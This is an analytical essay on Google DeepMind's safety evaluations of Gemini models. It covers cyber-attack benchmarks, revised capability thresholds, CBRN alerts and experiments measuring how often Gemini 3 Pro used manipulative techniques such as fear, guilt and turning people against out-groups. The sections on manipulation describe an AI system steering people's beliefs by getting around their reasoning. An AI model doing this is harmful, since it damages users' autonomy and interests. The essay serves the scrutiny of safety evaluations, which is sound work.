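| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The rule makes sense for an early warning because it detects abilities that have only just begun to appear. It also fits some parts of a real attack, since someone writing an exploit on their own computer can let a model try all night and keep the one version that works. It fits a live intrusion much less well, because defenders could notice any of the 74 failed break-ins.

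However, the rule hides the success rate, which the company's own threat model depends on. On average, a model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 runs for each success, and a model that succeeds half the time needs two. Both would probably get the same credit on the benchmark, though the first costs fifty times as much to use. Gemini 3 Pro could solve the 11 solved challenges nearly every time, or it could have solved each of them once in 75 tries, and an attacker would save far more in the first case. Google DeepMind must have the success rates, because it counted the attempts, but it didn't publish them.

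The number of attempts also complicates the comparison with older models. In an appendix, Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from "increased attempt budgets, longer step limits, and enhanced tool affordances compared to prior generations". But the same appendix lists 75 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts only than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the 2.0 models. It solved more than its direct predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with fewer attempts.

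The other two differences favoured the new model. The older models could take 40 steps per attempt. Gemini 3 Pro could take more, but the company doesn't say how many. It also had three tools the others lacked: Python on Windows systems, a reader for long files on Linux systems, and a custom web search. Some of the rise from 6 to 11 may therefore be due to the tools. The company concedes the comparison isn't strict, and says it would rather measure its newest model accurately than keep conditions constant, because older models are further from the critical levels.

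That is the right priority for deciding whether to raise an alert today, but it leaves unclear how fast the underlying models are improving. The company needs to know this to set the distance between the threshold and the CCL. Rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools would have largely answered the question, and would have shown whether the tests earlier in 2025 had underestimated that model.

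### From 0 of 13 to "not reached"

Google DeepMind has good reasons not to treat 11 of 12 as proof of severe danger. A model will normally pass the alert threshold some time before it reaches the CCL. Single tasks also leave out much of what makes attacks hard. Rodriguez and colleagues examined Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures and found that small syntax errors did the most damage in tasks with many steps, and that the model fell back on generic strategies or kept repeating minor variations. A model that overcomes such problems in a short exercise with 75 attempts can still fail in a long one.

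Other testers also moved from benchmarks built on isolated tasks to realistic environments, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The newsletter cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns that tests intended to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". Google DeepMind could hardly have kept relying on v1, and if it had wanted a reassuring result, it would have had little reason to report the 11 of 12 score so prominently.

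A score of 0 of 13 is still little evidence. Suppose the 13 challenges were a random sample of attacks of this kind, and the model could complete a share q of all such attacks within its allotted attempts. The chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − q)^13, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 21%. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a model that can complete one attack in five. The company would have needed 59 challenges without a success to lower the upper limit on q to 5%.

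The 13 challenges were not a random sample, because the company built them to be harder than v1 and to cover particular types of attack. The model may be more capable in practice than the zero suggests if the challenges are harder than most attacks that cause serious damage, or less capable if they are easier, for instance because nobody is defending the simulated network. The company doesn't say whether the simulations include active defenders. If the model also had 75 attempts at each of these challenges, the zeros would be evidence that its success rate on any one of them is low, since a rate above about 4% per attempt would be unlikely to produce 75 failures in a row.

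A bigger gap in the evidence is that Google DeepMind doesn't report partial progress, only that the model solved no challenge "end-to-end". A model that gets through each stage of a four-stage attack half the time will complete the whole attack about 6% of the time. At 30% per stage, that falls to less than 1%. So a model could fail nearly every run and still be useful at every stage. The company's transcripts would show whether Gemini 3 Pro usually failed at the first step or the last, which would be very different findings.

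This matters because the CCL concerns uplift, and a human attacker can take over where the model gets stuck. Google DeepMind writes that "full or partial automation" of the key skills is how AI would make sophisticated attacks cheaper. A model that fully automated phases accounting for 40% of an attack's cost would save the attacker 40%, even if it scored 0 of 13 for complete attacks. The v2 score is most informative about the danger from a model working alone, or from people who couldn't repair its mistakes. For a skilled criminal group, the v1 score may be more informative, and it had nearly doubled.

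External testers gave the model tasks based on realistic operations and found it faster than people on some of them, such as well-defined use of tools and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. The company's cyber security team noted that these findings were consistent with its own. However, doing better on easy tasks doesn't show whether a model has reached the critical level, and the company published no scores and did not say what counted as hard. The model's speed is still relevant to the threat model, since Rodriguez and colleagues list greater scale and speed among the main ways AI could increase the risk.

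Mowshowitz says Google set aside a failed old test in favour of a new one "which we aren't showing you at all". Partly because of Anthropic's reports around the same time about AI in real attacks, he believes that Gemini 3 probably gives substantial help with cyber attacks and that Google is playing this down. Substantial help doesn't by itself contradict Google's verdict, which is about harm at a severe scale. Google also has a reason to keep the challenges themselves private, since publishing them could spoil the test for future models.

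But that reason doesn't apply to the results. The company could have said how many stages the model completed, how many attempts it had, how long a human expert needs for each challenge, and what score would have meant reaching the CCL, such as one complete attack or half of the 13. It called the v2 findings preliminary but also wrote that they "confirm" the model is below the CCL, which is too strong a word for preliminary findings on 13 unpublished challenges. The experts who reviewed the results may have seen the partial scores and compared them with the cost estimates. If so, the company has a stronger case for its verdict than the one it published.

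The evidence makes it unlikely that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably carry out serious attacks on its own. Google published little on whether the model greatly reduced the resources capable people need for such attacks, beyond a v1 score that suggests it did. The company kept its cyber safeguards in place, which limits the harm if the verdict was wrong.

### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind explains in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the CCL. It has not been able to assume this for cyber security since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, so it has to test new models against the CCL more directly.

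In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro again met the alert threshold. It was more capable in cyber security than Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind judged that it still didn't reach the CCL. In November the company had said it hoped to publish more about v2, but the new card contains no challenge counts for either version, so the increase could be one more success or several.

In the card, the company reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse in Deep Think mode than without it, after allowing for the cost of running the model. Even with a lot of computing power, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable at hacking. The cost finding fits the threat model closely, because extra reasoning that costs more than it achieves doesn't help an attacker whose problem is expense. The company could have provided the same kind of cost comparison for Gemini 3 Pro.

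In May, Google again found a model below the CCL, this time Gemini 3.5 Flash. It had run additional cyber tests because earlier models in the Gemini 3 series had met the alert threshold, according to its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026). Google again gave no scores. By July, it was releasing Gemini 3.6 Flash with stronger safeguards against misuse for cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026).

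Throughout this period, a model past the alert threshold could receive only one of two published verdicts, alert met or CCL reached. The April 2026 framework introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the CCLs and mark significant rather than severe risks. Google DeepMind defined them only for CBRN and for ML R&D and misalignment, not for cyber security, where several models in a row had passed the alert threshold.

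The argument from failed attacks no longer seems to hold for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, which reportedly completed 12 of 12 simulated attacks. The v2 set had 13 challenges, so Google may have dropped one or used a different set, and the scores are comparable only if the challenges are similarly difficult. If they are, the change is far too large to be explained by small samples. The calculation that allows a true success rate of up to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro gives a rate of at least 78% for Argon.

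Google first gave Argon to a selected group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports Google's statement that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google DeepMind gives cyber security about seven pages in its Argon report, up from about two in the Gemini 3 Pro report, and separately tests how well the cyber safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them. Those tests now matter more, because when a model completes every simulated attack, its developer can no longer point to the ones it failed. The developer has to show either that real attacks are harder than the simulated ones or that the safeguards work.

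## Did new definitions change the outcome?

Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro by definitions that were eight weeks old when the model came out. Under the previous definitions, from February 2025, its Gemini 2.5 models had triggered two alerts, one for cyber attacks and one for CBRN weapons. Under the new ones, Gemini 3 Pro triggered only the cyber alert, although its reported CBRN benchmark scores were as good as its predecessors' or better. Critics have accused Google of moving its thresholds. They have focused on cyber attacks, but the evidence is stronger for CBRN.

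### The old and new wording

The table compares the CCLs in versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework. It leaves out the two misalignment levels, whose wording stayed the same. "Dual-use" protocols are laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses.

| Level | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Significant help for a low-resourced actor with dual-use protocols, which substantially increases the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Uplift for low to medium resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale |
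| Cyber uplift | Significant help with high-impact attacks, which cuts their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more" | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber autonomy | A drastic cut in the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security | No such level |
| Harmful manipulation | No such level | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, which adds expected harm at severe scale |
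| ML R&D: speed | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| ML R&D: automation | Can fully automate the AI research pipeline at a competitive cost | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

The old misuse levels mostly described what a model could help someone do, while the new ones describe how much harm would follow. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it had chosen its CCLs to be conservative and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. A model could therefore reach an old CCL without making severe harm much more likely. It can't reach a new misuse level that way because the definition now includes the added harm, and version 3.0 no longer contains the caveat.

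The new definitions seem to set a higher bar overall, but some of the details lower it. The CBRN level now covers help for actors with medium as well as low resources, and it no longer requires a mass casualty event. For cyber attacks, Version 3.0 compares a model with a world without generative AI, so all of the savings count, whereas under Version 2.0 only savings beyond what the AI tools of 2024 offered would count.

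In ML R&D, the company dropped the example of a doubling and the reference period, so "substantially" no longer has a number attached. It also dropped the word "can", so on a literal reading a model now reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it and AI progress has sped up, which is late for a level meant to trigger safeguards before release. The new automation level is easier to reach than the old one if "any team" means one team is enough, and about as hard if it means every team. None of these changes visibly affected the result for Gemini 3 Pro, which stayed below the alert threshold, as its predecessors had.

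### The tenfold test

The old cyber uplift level required a model to reduce the cost of an attack at least tenfold, which means removing at least 90% of the cost. A model that removed half the cost would achieve only a twofold reduction.

To reach the old level, a model had to make an attack at least ten times cheaper. That is impossible if any single phase that AI can't make cheaper accounts for more than 10% of the cost. Automating a phase that makes up half the cost, even for free, only halves the total. If all seven phases cost the same and a model did six of them for free, the attack would be seven times cheaper, which is still less than the tenfold reduction needed.

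The 2024 baseline made the test harder still. Suppose the AI tools of 2024 had cut the cost of an attack from 100 to 80. A new model would then have had to cut it to 8, which is 92% below the cost without AI.

A model could reach the new level without reaching the old one, or the reverse, because harm doesn't rise in step with attackers' savings. In an invented example, ten major attacks a year each do $1 billion in damage, and a model halves the cost of carrying them out. If that leads to five more attacks a year, the additional expected harm is $5 billion a year. The model is nowhere near the level in version 2.0 but may have reached the one in version 3.0, depending on whether $5 billion counts as severe. A tenfold saving, which would reach the version 2.0 level, might add little harm if fear of arrest deters attackers more than expense does, or if AI helps defenders just as much.

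Google DeepMind still considers costs, writing that the overall aim of its cyber tests on Gemini 3 Pro was to estimate the average cost reduction the model would offer attackers. That is close to the quantity in the old definition. If the company has even a rough estimate, it could say in one sentence whether the saving was anywhere near tenfold.

### The missing level and the missing sentence

Version 2.0 had a second cyber level, for models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind reasoned that people with limited expertise can already attack them, but that automation would make the attacks much cheaper and let criminals carry them out at scale. Version 3.0 has no such level, and the company gave no reason for removing it. By contrast, when it removed a general "autonomy" category from version 1.0 in February, it explained in a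 footnote where most of that risk now belonged.

Attacks on weak targets can still count towards the remaining cyber level, but only if they qualify as high-impact and add up to severe harm. Version 2.0 gave examples of high-impact attacks, such as stealing sensitive information from well-defended organisations or causing large, predictable effects on critical national infrastructure. Version 3.0 gives none, so it is unclear whether thousands of small break-ins at clinics and schools would qualify.

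Nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell how Gemini 3 Pro would have done against the old autonomy level. The company assessed that level with a separate set of hacking exercises, which it retired after reporting in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 73 of 76 easy ones, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Those scores left little room for improvement on the easy and medium exercises but plenty on the hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the newer simulated attacks, which suggests that it couldn't fully automate serious intrusions. That result is weaker evidence about attacks on organisations with few defences.

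The other omission is a sentence about pauses. Under version 2.0, if a model passed an alert threshold and posed risks that readily available safeguards couldn't handle, the response might involve "putting deployment or further development on hold until adequate mitigations can be applied." Version 3.0 removed this sentence but kept those around it, and version 3.1 didn't restore it.

Dropping the old sentence about a pause changed less than it seems to, because the sentence only said that a pause *might* be part of the response. Under both versions, a model that has reached a misuse CCL can't go on general release until Google's reviewers accept its safety case. Version 3.0 is stricter in one respect, because it requires that review before any external deployment, not just before general release. But it no longer explicitly mentions stopping development, or stopping anything at the alert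 stage. There is little reason to think that the old sentence would have delayed Gemini 3 Pro, since Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think while it was in force, and both had met the cyber alert threshold.

### How the CBRN alert disappeared

The CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 was based largely on the judgement of 15 specialists, eight from Google DeepMind's own staff and seven from outside. Google DeepMind had them go through attack scenarios with the model, then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help and how much time the attacker would save.

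Google DeepMind couldn't rule out the CCL when it launched Deep Think. By November it had done so, but it doesn't say whether it used the old definition or the new one. The order of its account suggests the old one, since it mentions the updated framework only after discussing Deep Think, in the next sentence, when it turns to Gemini 3 Pro.

The benchmarks don't explain why Gemini 3 Pro didn't set off an alert, since its scores were no worse than Deep Think's. Deep Think's extra reasoning might have made it more useful to an attacker than Gemini 3 Pro in its standard mode, but Google says later tests of Gemini 3 Pro in its own Deep Think mode agreed with the original assessment. Part of the explanation may be that Google now had preliminary results from the Panoplia laboratory trial, which could have persuaded its experts that good written answers help novices less than they had assumed.

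The company's own wording suggests that the new definition affected the result, which it introduces with "Under the updated FSF, which is more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". An invented example shows how much such a recalibration can matter. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000, and a model raises each person's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000. That tenfold increase in their ability could well count as the "substantial increase" in version 2.0. But the additional expected harm is only about nine deaths a year, which probably isn't "severe scale".

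This is a reasonable argument for measuring harm, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on the starting point. If the chance of success rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the increase is again tenfold, but the additional expected harm is about 900 deaths a year. Nobody knows the true starting point, and the specialists who tested Deep Think estimated it differently. Under the old definition, evaluators could at least judge a model mainly by how much it helped, without first agreeing on how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

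The new definition therefore probably helped to remove the alert, though we can't separate its effect from that of the trial and the other new tests using the published evidence. Google DeepMind could have separated them by assessing Deep Think again under version 3.0, or Gemini 3 Pro under version 2.0. The immediate consequences were small because the company kept its CBRN safeguards, but without an alert, it did so by choice rather than as part of a required response plan.

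### The accusation of moved thresholds

Within two days of the release, Panter (2025) made the accusation as a joke in *Working Notes*, writing that Google had dealt with its hacking alert by making the test harder so that the alert no longer went off. Panter admits to being flippant, and the joke is wrong because the alert stayed on. Google used the harder test to show that the model hadn't reached the CCL.

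Watchorn and Frederiksen, the vice chair and a board member of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, point out that Google changed both the definition of the cyber uplift level and the benchmark before it released Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a model that "may have" crossed the old level could therefore pass under the new one without being any safer. They object that Google controls the thresholds, the definitions and the tests, so outsiders can't tell a real improvement in safety from a reclassification, though they don't accuse the company of bad faith. They add that when a model is commercially important, revising the framework may be easier than delaying the launch.

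They are right about the order of events, but the two changes were separate. The framework doesn't require any particular benchmark, so Google DeepMind could have introduced its new challenges under the old definition too. It had already changed the older set once, noting in August that it had made a few challenges more realistic and therefore harder, which lowered earlier models' scores.

Whether Gemini 3 Pro crossed the old level is much less certain. When Gemini 2.5 Pro met the alert threshold in mid-2025, the company thought a revised model might reach the CCL within the next few months. Gemini 3 Pro was released in that period and scored much higher. In August, Google DeepMind had argued that Deep Think was below the CCL partly because it struggled with the harder challenges, which the company called representative of real-world scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of those challenges,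 so the company could no longer make that argument and had to rely on the newer set.

A developer has to build a new test when the old one becomes too easy, so this sequence doesn't prove much, though it looks bad. The tenfold requirement also counts in Google's favour. A model that solves isolated tasks but can't complete a single simulated attack probably leaves people with more than a tenth of the work. Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably fell short of the old cyber level as well, based on the published evidence. Watchorn and Frederiksen discuss only cyber security, and their argument would have been stronger if they had used the CBRN alert, where a published result did change.

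Google doesn't appear to have answered them directly, but it had already given its reasons. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the post that announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say the company "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance. They add that Google applies safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, and that the new version draws on lessons from using earlier versions. In the November report, Google DeepMind writes that its methods now assess additional expected harm more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation."

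The principle is hard to dispute. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, and if a model can reach a level harmlessly, safeguards for that level would be wasted effort and people might learn to ignore the warnings. But capability is easier to check than expected harm. Outsiders who see the cost estimates can argue about whether an attack became ten times cheaper, but they can't say much about expected harm while the company keeps its scenarios and harm estimates to itself. The company may well be measuring the right thing, but outsiders have become less able to check its results.

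The documents also don't show why Google made the change. The new definitions may reflect experience with Deep Think, when Google couldn't reach a verdict before launch under the old CBRN wording. They may also reflect early results from Gemini 3 Pro, but Google hasn't said when it first ran its safety tests on the model or who proposed the new wording. The timing fits either explanation. If Google had published results under both definitions for one generation of models, readers could have seen what difference the change made, and the motive would matter much less.

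### Tracked capability levels

In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels in version 3.1 of its framework, which cover some of the range below the CCLs. Flynn and colleagues' post, which Google updated at the time, says these levels will help the company spot "less extreme risks sooner".

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes these levels from alert thresholds, which only warn that a CCL may be near. A tracked level is a danger level in its own right. If a model reaches one, Google has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and for misuse risks its reviewers must find that risk acceptable before Google deploys the model externally. Google still has to make a full safety case only when a model reaches a CCL.

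One of the two tracked levels is for CBRN and covers uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". This could apply to a model like Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which gave substantial help with parts of an attack but apparently not enough to reach the CCL. The tracked level still doesn't restore the definition in version 2.0, because it too depends on the harm that would follow. The GovAI commentary notes that the framework doesn't explain where the boundary between significant and severe harm lies. This gives Google a great deal of freedom to decide which level a model has reached.

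The other tracked level is for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind took its wording almost unchanged from the lower of the two misalignment CCLs in version 3.0. Although its label is weaker, the new level has stronger consequences than the old CCL, which was only illustrative and set no conditions for release.

Google has no tracked level for cyber attacks, although it says it may add more tracked levels. Version 3.1 keeps the cyber CCL from version 3.0 and doesn't bring back the autonomy level. The alert threshold remains, but it may be closer to the CCL than before. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described its alert thresholds as significantly below the CCLs, while the glossary in version 3.1 places them "marginally earlier". A model that made attacks five times cheaper, but didn't add expected harm on a severe scale, would therefore reach no danger level and would at most set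 off an alert.

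## How well could the model manipulate people?

Gemini 3 Pro changed people's opinions more often than a set of flashcards did, but Google DeepMind judged that it was not close to the danger level for harmful manipulation. The company had added that level in version 3.0 of its framework. In November 2025 it supported its judgment with a few ratios in a chart. In March 2026 its researchers published a much larger study of the same model, with enough detail to translate such ratios into numbers of people.

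### A level defined by outcomes

A model reaches harmful manipulation level 1 if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings by interacting with people, and if additional expected harm at severe scale would reasonably follow. Google DeepMind doesn't list the settings, saying only that it focused on high-risk areas where its own experts thought severe harm "least remote". It calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it may change both the level and how it assesses models against it.

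Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives the person reasons and evidence to weigh. A chatbot would be manipulating a patient if it invented a deadline to rush their decision, but not if it told them about a real side effect.

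The company's threat model comes from a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's judgement, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm results when the attempt succeeds, and includes lost money, injury, distress and damage to democracy. Google DeepMind counts only outcome harm towards the CCL, because the framework is about what a model can cause. A model that constantly tried to manipulate people but always failed would therefore not reach the CCL.

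The company measured both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. Its conclusion depends mainly on efficacy.

### How often the model tried

To measure propensity, the company used an automated system to look for manipulative techniques in transcripts from the efficacy test, which involved real people, and from simulations in which a second chatbot played a user with a decision to make. In the control version, Gemini 3 Pro only had to help the user decide. In the adversarial version, it had to persuade the user of a particular position, and its instructions included manipulative techniques that it could use but didn't have to.

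Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both versions of the test. The control result is more surprising because nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. Google DeepMind gave no frequencies, so the rise could have been from 1% of replies to 2%, or from 10% to 40%. Mowshowitz suspects the numbers are bad because he assumes the company would otherwise have published them. The company wrote that it had seen no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective. It said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look into further safeguards.

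External testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on how malicious users might exploit it. They classified the responses using a model that they had checked against experts' judgement, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful ones. Google doesn't give the rate, but even 1% would mean about 750 harmful responses. As Mowshowitz points out, the testers measured propensity but not efficacy, which Google considers more important.

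Other outside evidence is less favourable to Gemini. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models tried to persuade users nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on plainly harmful ones. GPT and Claude models later improved on this test, while Gemini got worse. This is consistent with the external testers' findings, because a model can refuse to write extremist propaganda and still argue for a conspiracy theory when asked.

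### How often it worked

For the efficacy test, the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. A group of 421 talked with a chatbot that had been given the adversarial instructions, and the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants rated the direction and strength of their opinion before and after. The researchers also recorded whether participants were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

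Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and Google says the results "did not near alert thresholds". It cites both findings to support its verdict. The comparison between models is the weaker evidence, because it is reassuring only if Gemini 2.5 Pro was well below the manipulation level, and the framework had no such level when Google released that model.

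The chart gives the results as odds ratios. Mowshowitz cites two of them, 3.44 and 3.57, without saying which model or measure they belong to. The 3.57 is almost certainly Gemini 3 Pro's best result for belief change, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of the next model's card, puts that result at 3.6. The 3.44 may be Gemini 3 Pro's score on a second measure of belief change. It probably isn't the previous model's score, because Mowshowitz thinks the new model's advantage in belief change looks significant, and a rise from 3.44 to 3.57 would be small. He also notes that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor at changing behaviour, and asks whether it had refused to try.

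### Odds ratios and baselines

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20% of people change their minds, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If a share p of people change their minds after reading flashcards, and the odds ratio is R, the share who change their minds after talking to the chatbot is Rp / (1 − p + Rp).

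With a ratio of 3.5, close to the figures that Mowshowitz cites, the result depends heavily on p:

| Changed their minds after flashcards | Changed their minds after the chatbot | Extra people per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 5 |
| 10% | 28% | 18 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 |
| 60% | 84% | 24 |

The odds ratio is the same in the first and third rows, but the chatbot fails with 93 people out of 100 in the first and succeeds with most of them in the third. The company published no baselines in November, so Mowshowitz objected that its ratios could mean anything from "basically universal success all the way to almost nothing". He was right, because the CCL requires a model to change beliefs "substantially", and nobody could judge that from the ratios alone.

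### Other problems with the November test

Mowshowitz also objects that the company changed several things at once. The model had both instructions to persuade and a set of manipulative tricks, so the results don't show how much the tricks contributed. He seems to think the comparison group talked to a model that was merely helpful, which was true only of the simulations. But his objection also applies to the comparison with flashcards, which adds another difference because one group read while the other had a conversation. Changing several things at once makes it harder to tell whether the test measured manipulation or just skill at arguing, but it matters little for estimating the danger, because a malicious user would combine whatever works.

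The study may also have found no significant difference between the two models because it was too small. If the 421 people in the chatbot group were split evenly, each model had about 210. If one model changed 45% of minds and the other 55%, a standard significance test with groups of that size would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. The chart's caption could also mean 421 people for each model, which would raise the chance to about 83%, but that is hard to reconcile with a total of 610. The company could have avoided this problem by stating how large a difference its data could rule out.

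A deeper problem is that the test leaves out the influence an AI could gain by knowing someone for a long time. The participants knew they were in an experiment, and they talked to an unfamiliar chatbot about a topic it had been given. Mowshowitz thinks such tests are worth running but doubts they resemble the real danger. He quotes Peter Barnett, who mocks people who dismiss AI "superpersuasion" as science fiction while planning to let an AI adviser write their emails, manage their schedules and give them life advice. Such an adviser would have months to learn what persuades a person and to earn their trust. The CCL's wording, "over the course of interactions", is broad enough to include such long-term influence.

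Despite these faults, Google tested a risk that the other major developers did not treat as a top-level threat. Mowshowitz thinks Google is right to treat it as one. The method also had an advantage over the expert judgements behind much of the CBRN verdict, because the researchers observed the people the model was trying to influence.

### The study of 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They split participants about equally among three groups. One group read one-sided cards. The other two talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. With one of these groups, the model had instructions not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. With the other, it had explicit instructions to use particular manipulative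 techniques.

The policy questions included whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK). In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a £1 bonus on their strategy. In health, they compared two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had made up the charities, funds and supplements, and told the participants so afterwards.

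The study measures belief change in two ways. People who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model counted as a "flip" if they crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale. People who were neutral or already agreed counted as having a strengthened belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A flip can therefore be a small change, such as from 49 to 51.

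The percentages below are calculated from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The last column compares the model, when instructed to manipulate, with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
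| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| Finance: choice flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (not significant) |
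| Health: paid for trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (not significant) |

(The 3.44 for finance has nothing to do with the 3.44 in the November chart.)

Given these baselines, the ratios are unlikely to mean "almost nothing". If the flashcards in November worked about as well as the policy cards in March, a ratio of 3.57 would mean that the model flipped about 62% of opponents, or strengthened the beliefs of about 76% of the others. Those figures are probably too high, because no policy ratio in the larger study exceeded 2.10, and the highest of several results from a small sample tends to overstate the true effect. The November participants were also all British, while the March figures combine three countries.

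The counts also show why odds ratios are a poor basis for an alert threshold. Under manipulative instructions, the model strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance. The flashcards used for comparison did so for 58% of their readers in health but only 17% in finance, so the odds ratios were 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance. Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, which matches the ratios but not the model's own percentages. They suggest that people may have found the health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, more appealing than analysts' opinions. If Google's alert threshold is a ratio of this kind, better flashcards could bring a model below it without making the model any less persuasive.

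### Did the manipulative techniques help?

Separating the two sets of instructions largely answers Mowshowitz's complaint about mixed variables. In public policy, the subject closest to the November test, the model did about as well without manipulative instructions as with them, and none of the four measures differed significantly. In finance, only strengthened choices differed significantly. The instructions mattered more in health, where the model without them strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Participants in that group also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other two subjects did. The researchers think the model's built-in caution on health topics may have been partly responsible.

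So most of the effect on political opinions seems to have come from a one-sided conversation, with the tricks adding little. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy. The test is an imperfect measure of manipulation, but the persuasion it measured could still do harm, because someone who wanted to talk thousands of people into a bad investment wouldn't care whether the model used guilt or carefully selected facts.

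The study also measured Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue when it was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only a goal. With simulated users, the rates were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%. When the model only had to help a simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%. This low rate makes the rise in the November control condition seem less alarming, since the new model's rate was probably low even after the increase. All of these numbers are approximate because another language model counted the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

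The model was not reliably more successful when it used more cues. Appeals to fear and guilt, two of the three most common types, were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Turning people against an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more belief change. These are only correlations, and the model may have tried fear and guilt mostly on people who were already resisting. Still, they support the company's decision to test propensity and efficacy separately, and fit its earlier observation that Gemini 3 Pro's extra cues had not made it more effective.

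### What remains untested

Akbulut and colleagues did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro in their study, so the comparison between the two models still depends on the small November sample. Outsiders could now repeat the comparison. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's announcement of the study, King (2026) says the company is releasing all the materials needed to run experiments by the study's method.

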